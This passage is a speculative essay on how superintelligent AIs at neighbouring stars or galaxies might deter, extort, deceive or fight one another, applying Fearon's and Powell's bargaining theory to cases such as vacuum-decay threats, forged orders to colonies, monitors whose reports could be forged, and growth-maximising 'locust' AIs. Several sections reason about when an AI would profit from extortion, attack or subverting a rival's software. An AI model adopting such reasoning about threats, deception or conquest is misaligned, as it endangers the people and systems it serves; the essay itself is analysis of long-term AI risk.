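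A patient attacker is much harder to deter. In Shulman's example, conquest returns a million times the energy spent on it, so the defender would have to destroy all but a millionth of the value to make the attack unprofitable. A star-scale AI could destroy its swarm, but it probably couldn't use up its star in time, so scorched earth is a weak deterrent between neighbouring stars.

The attacker also has to believe the threat. An AI that has already lost gains nothing by ruining its system, and if it has hidden machines among the comets, it may hope to recover the star later. The defender could make the threat more believable by building a device that automatically ruins the system if it is invaded. But the announcement of the device would have to reach the attacker before its fleet left. Otherwise, the defender might have to carry out a threat that had no chance to deter anyone.

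If an AI could create a bubble of vacuum decay, it would have the most complete form of scorched earth. Nobody could gain from conquering an AI that would respond by destroying the whole region. This ability might make borders safer from conquest, at least while everyone who had it wanted to live and none of their devices malfunctioned.

### Using the same weapon to make demands

An AI could also use the same device for extortion. Besides "stay out of my system or I will destroy it", it could say "give me the next ten systems or I will destroy yours". A rival looking at the weapon from ten light-years away couldn't tell which threat it was for.

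An AI could threaten to burn the swarm of a rival at a neighbouring star, which requires nothing as exotic as vacuum decay. Even an inefficient attack would use only about eight days of the attacker's output, while the victim would need about 31 years to rebuild, so the victim would lose roughly 1,400 times as much energy as the attacker used. If the victim thought there was a 50% chance that the attacker would follow through, it might give up as much as about 15 years of output to prevent the attack.

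Giving in once might not be enough, because the attacker would still have its lasers and could make another demand. Rivals would have less reason to threaten a victim known never to give in. The victim could also threaten to burn the attacker's swarm in return. Between equals, this would make extortion much less attractive, but a foothold with only a few thousand tonnes of machinery couldn't make such a threat on its own.

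If the attacker demanded power, the victim would have to send it across ten light-years by pointing a powerful laser at the attacker, which both sides might dislike. A promise to leave certain empty stars unsettled would be simpler, since the attacker could later check with a telescope that the victim had kept it.

An attacker could threaten another galaxy with a siege. Millidge writes in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that a sufficiently stubborn attacker could bombard another galaxy indefinitely, even with no prospect of conquering it. The defender would survive but could never safely gather its industry or its largest minds in one place. He considers this unlikely because the attacker would have to keep using a small but significant share of its energy for little benefit. If the threat alone succeeded, the attacker would not need to use that energy, although each round of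 demand and reply would take five million years.

Vacuum decay would let even a very weak AI extort others, because the victim's size and defenses wouldn't matter. Carrying out the threat would also kill the AI that made it, so an AI that valued its own survival would have trouble convincing anyone it would go through with it. Stone worries more about AIs with no interest in surviving. An AI that wanted to end suffering might accept a rival's promise to end it instead of money or territory, but if the two were ten light-years apart, it couldn't see whether the rival had kept the promise until at least 20 years after sending its demand.

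### Forged orders and hostile software

A distant colony is easier to deceive if it waits for instructions from home. Suppose a rival takes over the home system's computers and orders a colony ten light-years away to switch off its defenses. The colony could see a beam attack on the home swarm, but it might not see a takeover by software. If it asked for confirmation, the answer would take 20 years to arrive and would come from the same rival.

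Millidge leaves cyber warfare out of his analysis but expects it to favour the defender completely in the long run. His main reason is cryptography, which strongly favours the defender when both sides are evenly matched. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of possible keys but adds almost no work for the key's owner.

A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. An ordinary computer running near the temperature of empty space must use at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules to erase a bit. Even if it erased only one bit per key, searching half the keys would use as much energy as 25 billion Suns give off in five billion years. A quantum computer would need only about 10³⁸ steps, which would be much more feasible for a star-scale AI, but doubling the key length would make the search infeasible again. A reversible computer could avoid much of the energy use but would still have to perform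 all the steps.

A probe could even carry a long list of random numbers, with the only other copy kept in its home system. If both sides used each number only once to encrypt their messages, a rival couldn't read them however much computing power it had, and a similar method would expose nearly all forgeries. This protection would last until the numbers ran out or somebody stole them.

Cryptography protects the message but can't guarantee that the sender is still loyal. If a rival captures the home system, it may also capture the keys. The colony could require approval from several systems before obeying a dangerous order, so that a rival would have to take over, say, three of five. This would also slow down legitimate orders, and a colony under attack might need to act without orders.

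Software can also have flaws that no key protects against. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking, greater effort by both sides eventually favours the defender, because the defender finds and repairs every flaw. A mature AI might reach that point. But a rival that captures one probe can study its software for centuries, and if every colony runs an identical copy, a single undiscovered flaw could let the rival into all of them. Millidge's conclusion seems reasonable for two careful, mature AIs, but only if they have already found nearly all the flaws in their software.

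A rival could also try persuasion. Millidge sets this aside by assuming that each civilisation is run by a fairly unified AI, with error correction everywhere to prevent its parts from developing different ideas. That assumption is less plausible over long distances. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg points out that one side of an intergalactic civilisation might not learn for a billion years that the other side had made a deal with aliens, which could lead to very inconsistent results. A rival could exploit this by offering different bargains to different colonies. Sandberg thinks a civilisation should settle some standards before it expands, while everyone can still talk to each other.

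### Would distant copies keep the same goals?

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would allow institutions to remain stable for extremely long periods. An institution could store complex values digitally, preserve them with error correction, and keep copies in many places in case one were destroyed. They expect that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent agent would interrupt this stability.

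The error correction itself is easy. Suppose an AI's goals take up 10¹⁵ bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would collect about a thousand errors every year. If the AI kept three copies and corrected each bit once a year by majority vote, an error would get through about once in 330 million years, or once in 10²⁰ years with five copies.

Preserving the data doesn't guarantee that the AI will keep acting on it the same way. The method works best if an AI's goals are stored separately from the rest of its thinking, so that it can learn without changing them. If its goals are mixed in with everything else it has learned, new knowledge could change what it wants even if no bit ever flips by accident. An AI could keep an exact copy of its original self and run it occasionally to judge whether its successors had drifted. But the old copy might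 not understand the new situation, and an AI that rejected every unfamiliar idea would have to stop learning about some subjects.

Distance makes checking slower. If each copy reconsidered its goals once a century, two copies ten light-years apart could check each other's goals several times between revisions. Copies in the Milky Way and Andromeda would each go through 50,000 revisions before one could question the other and get an answer. Drift is therefore a much smaller problem for an AI whose copies are in neighbouring star systems than for one that holds several galaxies.

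A hostile neighbour is the kind of intelligent agent that *AGI and Lock-In* makes an exception for. Majority voting corrects random errors because they rarely affect most copies at once, but a rival could deliberately alter three copies out of five. An AI could protect itself by giving its colonies different software with the same goals, so that one flaw wouldn't expose them all. This would make it harder to verify that the goals were the same.

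## Would superintelligent rivals have reason to fight?

An AI that could burn its neighbour's swarm within days might still do better by making a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war brings losses to both sides. Both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war produced and avoiding those losses. He therefore asks what stops rational rivals from finding such an agreement.

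Fearon's argument may apply better to AIs than to governments. He sets aside leaders who are irrational and leaders who gain from a war while their citizens suffer the losses. A superintelligent AI should make fewer mistakes than human leaders, and one that runs a whole star system would suffer the losses from its wars itself.

### A deal that both sides prefer

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are ten light-years apart, and both want a nearby system that is worth 100 to each. If they fight over it, A has a 60% chance of winning the whole system. A would lose resources worth 15 in the war, and B would lose resources worth 10.

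Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A, and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers peace if it gets more than 45, and B prefers peace if it gets more than 30, so any deal that gives A between 45 and 70 is better for both. If p is A's chance of winning, and the costs c are fractions of the system's value, A's share can be anything from

p − c_A to p + c_B

The range is as wide as the two AIs' combined losses from the fighting itself, so when those losses are small, there is little room for agreement. This is a problem for very patient AIs. In Shulman's example, an attacker uses a thousand years of a star's output to win a billion years of it. If each side's losses were that small relative to the prize, A's share would have to be between 59.9999 and 60.0001. The risk of permanent losses widens the range much more than the energy used in the war does. If fighting also gave each AI a 10%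 chance of losing a home system worth another 100, the range would be about 50 to 70.

Aversion to risk can also give rivals a reason to settle. Fearon points out that rivals who dislike gambling would prefer some deals to war even if fighting destroyed nothing and used no resources. Suppose each AI values its share of the territory by the square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. A would then accept a guaranteed 36% of the territory instead of a 60% chance of all of it, and B would accept 16% instead of a 40% chance. Both would prefer peace if A's share were between 36% and 84%. An AI that considers twice as much territory exactly twice as good doesn't have this reason to settle.

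Fearon gives three reasons why rational rivals might fail to reach a deal: they hide information from each other, they can't trust each other's promises, or they can't divide what they are fighting over.

### Hidden strength and slow messages

Suppose A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, and B thinks it has a 70% chance. A insists on at least 45 and B on at least 60, which adds up to more than the system is worth. Fearon argues that two fully rational rivals with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this must come from something at least one side is hiding. Mature AIs know the same physics and weapon designs, but each could still hide how many factories and launchers it has among its comets.

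An AI may not be able to prevent a war simply by telling its rival how strong it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon says Japan couldn't correct the Russians because they had no reason to believe a claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

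Light delay might make it safer to reveal hidden strength. An AI could let a hidden factory give off detectable heat for a week, then move it long before a beam fired in response could arrive. But a simple heater could look the same from ten light-years away, so the display might show only that the AI had power to spare.

Negotiating by radio would be slow, since ten rounds of offers and replies would take 200 years. Even one round might take too long, because a young colony that doubled every five months would grow by 14 orders of magnitude before the reply arrived.

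An AI could save time by sending a copy of itself as an envoy. The envoy would take ten years to arrive as a radio signal, could then settle everything within a day, and would need another ten years to report the result. But it would run on the rival's computers, where the rival could search its memory, so the sender would have to leave military secrets out of the copy. Without them, the envoy would be less able to prove how strong its side was.

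### Why a lottery might not settle it

A star system should be easier to divide than a throne, which is one of Fearon's examples of a prize that only one side can have. Two AIs can share a star's light, split its planets, or trade one system for another. Fearon thinks few disputes are indivisible, because rivals can usually add a payment or take turns. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to decide which family gets a construction contract.

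*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) extends the lottery idea by treating war itself as a lottery in which both sides also suffer losses. If A and B instead drew lots for the system at odds of 60 to 40, A's chance would be worth 60, compared with 45 from war, and B's would be worth 40, compared with 30. They could base the draw on the flickering of a distant galaxy, which both can measure and neither can control. But the loser could still refuse to give up the system, so Powell concludes that indivisible prizes are really a problem of trust.

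### Promises and shifts in power

Fearon illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a fair duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Playing the game repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly may not survive to play again.

In the example of A and B, suppose A's chance of winning is 75% if it strikes first and 45% if B does. A now needs at least 60 to prefer peace, and B needs at least 45, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that an advantage this large often causes war by itself, and notes that Europe's powers had the weapons of 1914 while they were still at peace. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle, by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept.

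A coming shift in power can also eliminate the range of deals that both sides would accept, even if neither side gains by surprise. Suppose A's industry in the contested system is growing faster than B's, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from 60% to 90% within a few decades. After that, A won't accept less than 90 − 15 = 75, so B can expect at most 25. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so it attacks. A could offer B the whole system until the shift, but a few decades of control would be worth little to a patient B.

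Both sides would be better off if A promised B 35 forever. A would keep 65, more than the 45 it can expect from a war now. But once A grew strong, it could get at least 75 by fighting, so it would have a reason to break the promise, and B knows this. They could still make a deal if A's chance of winning were going to rise by less than 25 percentage points, which is the two sides' combined losses from war.

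Powell measures the cost of war differently, as the share d of the prize that fighting destroys. If one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, very patient rivals fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If a foothold's chance of winning a war will grow from almost nothing to 50%, a patient neighbour attacks now unless the war would destroy at least a third of the prize. Burning a swarm that takes 31 years to rebuild destroys less than a hundred-millionth of what a star like the Sun will produce in its remaining life. By this rule, nearly any shift in power would lead a patient AI to attack.

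That conclusion is too strong, because the rule assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. Survivors can hide among the comets, and the foothold's home system can retaliate. An attack now is worth much less if the attacker has to fight again later. The AIs could also prevent the shift in power by landing equal factories in the contested system and letting them grow at the same rate. Neither would then have to trust the other's promise about what it would do once it was stronger.

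The contested system could itself be a source of power. If A and B have one system each, whoever wins a third will have twice the other's output, but if they have 100 each, the winner will have only 1% more. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which concessions never lead to war as long as each one shifts power only slightly. War can occur when one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, suddenly makes its owner much stronger. By this reasoning, the first few systems that two neighbours dispute are the most dangerous.

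### Paying for defense forever

Powell also explains why a state may have reason to fight even when the balance of power isn't shifting: guarding against a rival may cost more than getting rid of it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

An AI that stays at peace has to defend itself for billions of years. By the earlier arithmetic, if attackers need k times the resources of defenders, it must devote 1/k of its output to defense to be safe from an equal that commits everything to an attack. If it goes to war and removes the threat, it can use that share for other things forever, but we assume that it loses everything if it fails. A patient AI that ignores the resources used up in the war should then fight if its chance of removing the threat is higher than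 1 − 1/k, the share of its output that it would have left after defense at peace.

| Cost ratio k | Output spent on defense forever | Chance of success that makes war better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |

An AI that also expected to capture its rival's star would need only half these chances. But a rival that has already built its defenses is hard to remove at any of the higher ratios. An AI therefore has the strongest motive to attack when its rival hasn't armed yet or when defense has only a slight advantage, as it may between neighbouring stars.

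### Agreements made before departure

Rivals from the same home system can bargain without long delays only before their probes leave, while messages take minutes and each side can inspect the other's factories. They could agree on who gets which stars and build the agreement into the AI aboard every probe.

Each side would first have to check that the other's probes ran the approved software and nothing else. It could do this by taking some of them apart. If 1% of the probes did not comply, dismantling 500 chosen at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one that didn't. If only one in a trillion did not comply, a sample that size would almost certainly miss them.

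A single replicator could be enough, because it can grow into a whole industry within decades. The inspectors would therefore also have to watch every launch. A secret launch would use too little energy to show up clearly in a swarm's accounts, so the inspectors would need to guard the launchers themselves.

Inspection gets much harder after landing, because the replicator builds new machines from local rock that nobody from the other side has seen. A telescope ten light-years away could show whether a star had a swarm, and perhaps whether a long launcher pointed at a neighbour, but not whether the AI there still followed the agreement. The most useful terms would therefore cover large, visible things, such as which stars must stay empty.

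Each settlement could also host a sealed copy of the other side's AI as a monitor. But the settlement would have centuries to break into the monitor and forge its reports, and even genuine reports would take ten years to arrive.

Punishment would be slow too. The first beam could land no sooner than 20 years after a settlement broke the agreement, and by then a young industry that doubled every year would have grown a million times larger. A mature system already uses all its star's light and can't grow that fast, so 20 years of cheating would gain it at most 20 years of output. Agreements should therefore be easier to enforce between mature systems than between young ones.

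Before leaving, the rivals could also merge instead of promising to share. They could build a single AI that pursues both their goals, weighted 60 to 40, and put it on every probe. Neither side would then be left to break the agreement, except on any probes that escaped the merger. Both rivals would have to understand the new AI's goals well enough to be sure that it wasn't one of them in disguise.

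In his talk on whether good values can compete, Carlsmith is optimistic that such coordination could prevent many races that leave everyone worse off, and he notes a common hope that better technology will make coordination easier. That hope seems most plausible for rivals who can still inspect each other at close range, which AIs that first meet between the stars couldn't do.

### Would a paperclip maximiser stay home?

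A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and doesn't value peace for its own sake. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge argues that even this AI wouldn't invade neighbouring galaxies once everyone had finished settling, because the invasion would use far more energy than it gained and leave the AI with fewer paperclips than staying home. Wiblin repeats the claim.

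If the AI spent 1% of its galaxy's output on a war that lasted a billion years, it would use ten million years of output. If an equal galaxy would provide ten billion years of output, winning it would return a thousand times what the war used, so the war would be worth fighting with just over a 0.1% chance of success. Millidge's conclusion therefore can't rest only on the energy a war would use. It also requires the chance of conquest to be tiny, as he believes it is against a well-prepared galaxy.

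The claim is weaker between neighbouring stars, where the energy a patient attacker needs is trivial compared with a star's lifetime output. Suppose the two systems are worth the same, and attacking gives an AI a 10% chance of winning its neighbour's system and a 5% chance of losing its own. It should attack, but if the chance of losing its own system were 15%, it should stay home. At this distance, fear of retaliation is its main reason to stay home. Even if it doesn't attack, it might demand part of its neighbour's territory in exchange for peace.

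Other attackers could have reason to fight even if they gained no resources. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering. Its neighbour causes some pain but insists that it makes life better on average. The first civilisation would want to take resources away from its neighbour even if it couldn't use them itself.

Such an attacker doesn't have to land anything. If the neighbour's swarm was undefended, the attacker could burn it each time the neighbour rebuilt it. This would take less than a tenth of a percent of the attacker's output and keep the neighbour from using most of its star's light. Wars of this kind make sense for an AI that values something else more than resources, though Millidge calls them "irrational" because the attacker loses resources. The neighbour could still fire back, or move its minds to fusion-powered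 habitats among the comets, where the attacker couldn't see whether they were suffering.

Wiblin suggests that an attacker that wants a neighbour to stop doing something could often achieve this through negotiation or trade, with smaller losses than by fighting. If the neighbour valued the activity at 5 units of resources and the other side would give up 20 to end it, any transfer between those amounts would leave both better off. If the objection was to suffering, the neighbour might redesign its minds to do the same work without pain. But compensating rivals for ending suffering also gives them a reason to threaten more of it, and the side offering compensation would need a way to check that they had stopped.

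Bargaining fails completely if the attacker values harming the defender for its own sake. Suppose A in the original example counted the harm done to B as a gain of 30. A would then gain 15 from the war, before counting the system it might win. It would demand at least 75 to stay at peace, but B would give up at most 70.

### Rivals that value growth itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is roughly that AIs with good values have no built-in disadvantage in competition, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. The name comes from a mathematical argument that in some games the player who moves second can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

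Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian AI, which wants as much well-being as possible, competing with a paperclip maximiser. Both would gather resources, arm and negotiate in the same way, and differ only in what they built at the end. If the assumption holds, an AI that starts with a tenth of the resources can expect to keep roughly a tenth.

The assumption may not hold for "locusts", Carlsmith's word for AIs that want to consume resources and grow as fast as possible, not to build anything with them. A locust might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian AI that did the same would destroy what it was competing for. It could agree with a paperclip maximiser not to burn resources this way, because both want resources left to use at the end. A locust would see nothing to gain from such an agreement, and Carlsmith thinks it would refuse to limit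 weapons for the same reason.

Some bargains with locusts should still be possible. If A were a locust that enjoyed building weapons so much that it lost nothing by fighting, it would demand at least 60 of the contested system instead of 45. B would still give up as much as 70, so the two could divide the system even though they couldn't agree to disarm. An impatient locust should also be easier to deter than a patient paperclip maximiser, because a star's distant future is worth less to it. The most dangerous locusts would be those that want the most growth in the very long run.

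Good values could put an AI at a disadvantage in other ways. It might refuse to lie or to destroy a harmless settlement. It might have to protect biological humans, who can't scatter among the comets as easily as machines. It might also want time to think before it expands, and if its rival is at a neighbouring star, a 20-year delay can lose it every system but its own.

Carlsmith admits that he makes his argument easier by choosing which rival to compare good values with. A real rival might have its own scruples or fragile creatures to protect. He also doubts that AIs can be ranked by a single measure of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

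Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favors defense. Their confidence surprises him, though he doesn't claim to know the physics himself. The commenter who gave defense an 80% chance replied that doing nothing about locusts would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's value. If territory is easy to defend, locusts can't take what others have already settled.

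The strength of this reply depends on the cost ratio. At a ratio of 100, holding off a locust of equal size takes only 1% of an AI's output. At a ratio of 1.2, the AI keeps its stars but has only 17% of its output left for its other goals. A defensive advantage also doesn't help an AI that loses the race for empty systems.

Someone in Carlsmith's audience asked what would happen if aliens were locusts. He answered that we would lose to them or end up in a wasteful arms race, but he suspects life is too rare for us to meet any. If civilisations with separate origins are as far apart as the grabby aliens model implies, they would meet mostly between galaxies, where defense is strongest. Locusts from the same home system are a greater danger to neighbouring stars, and they are the only kind anyone could prevent.

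Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require stopping locusts from arising or growing powerful. That would take a lot of control over what kinds of minds anyone may create. He finds such control frightening too, and compares it to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.
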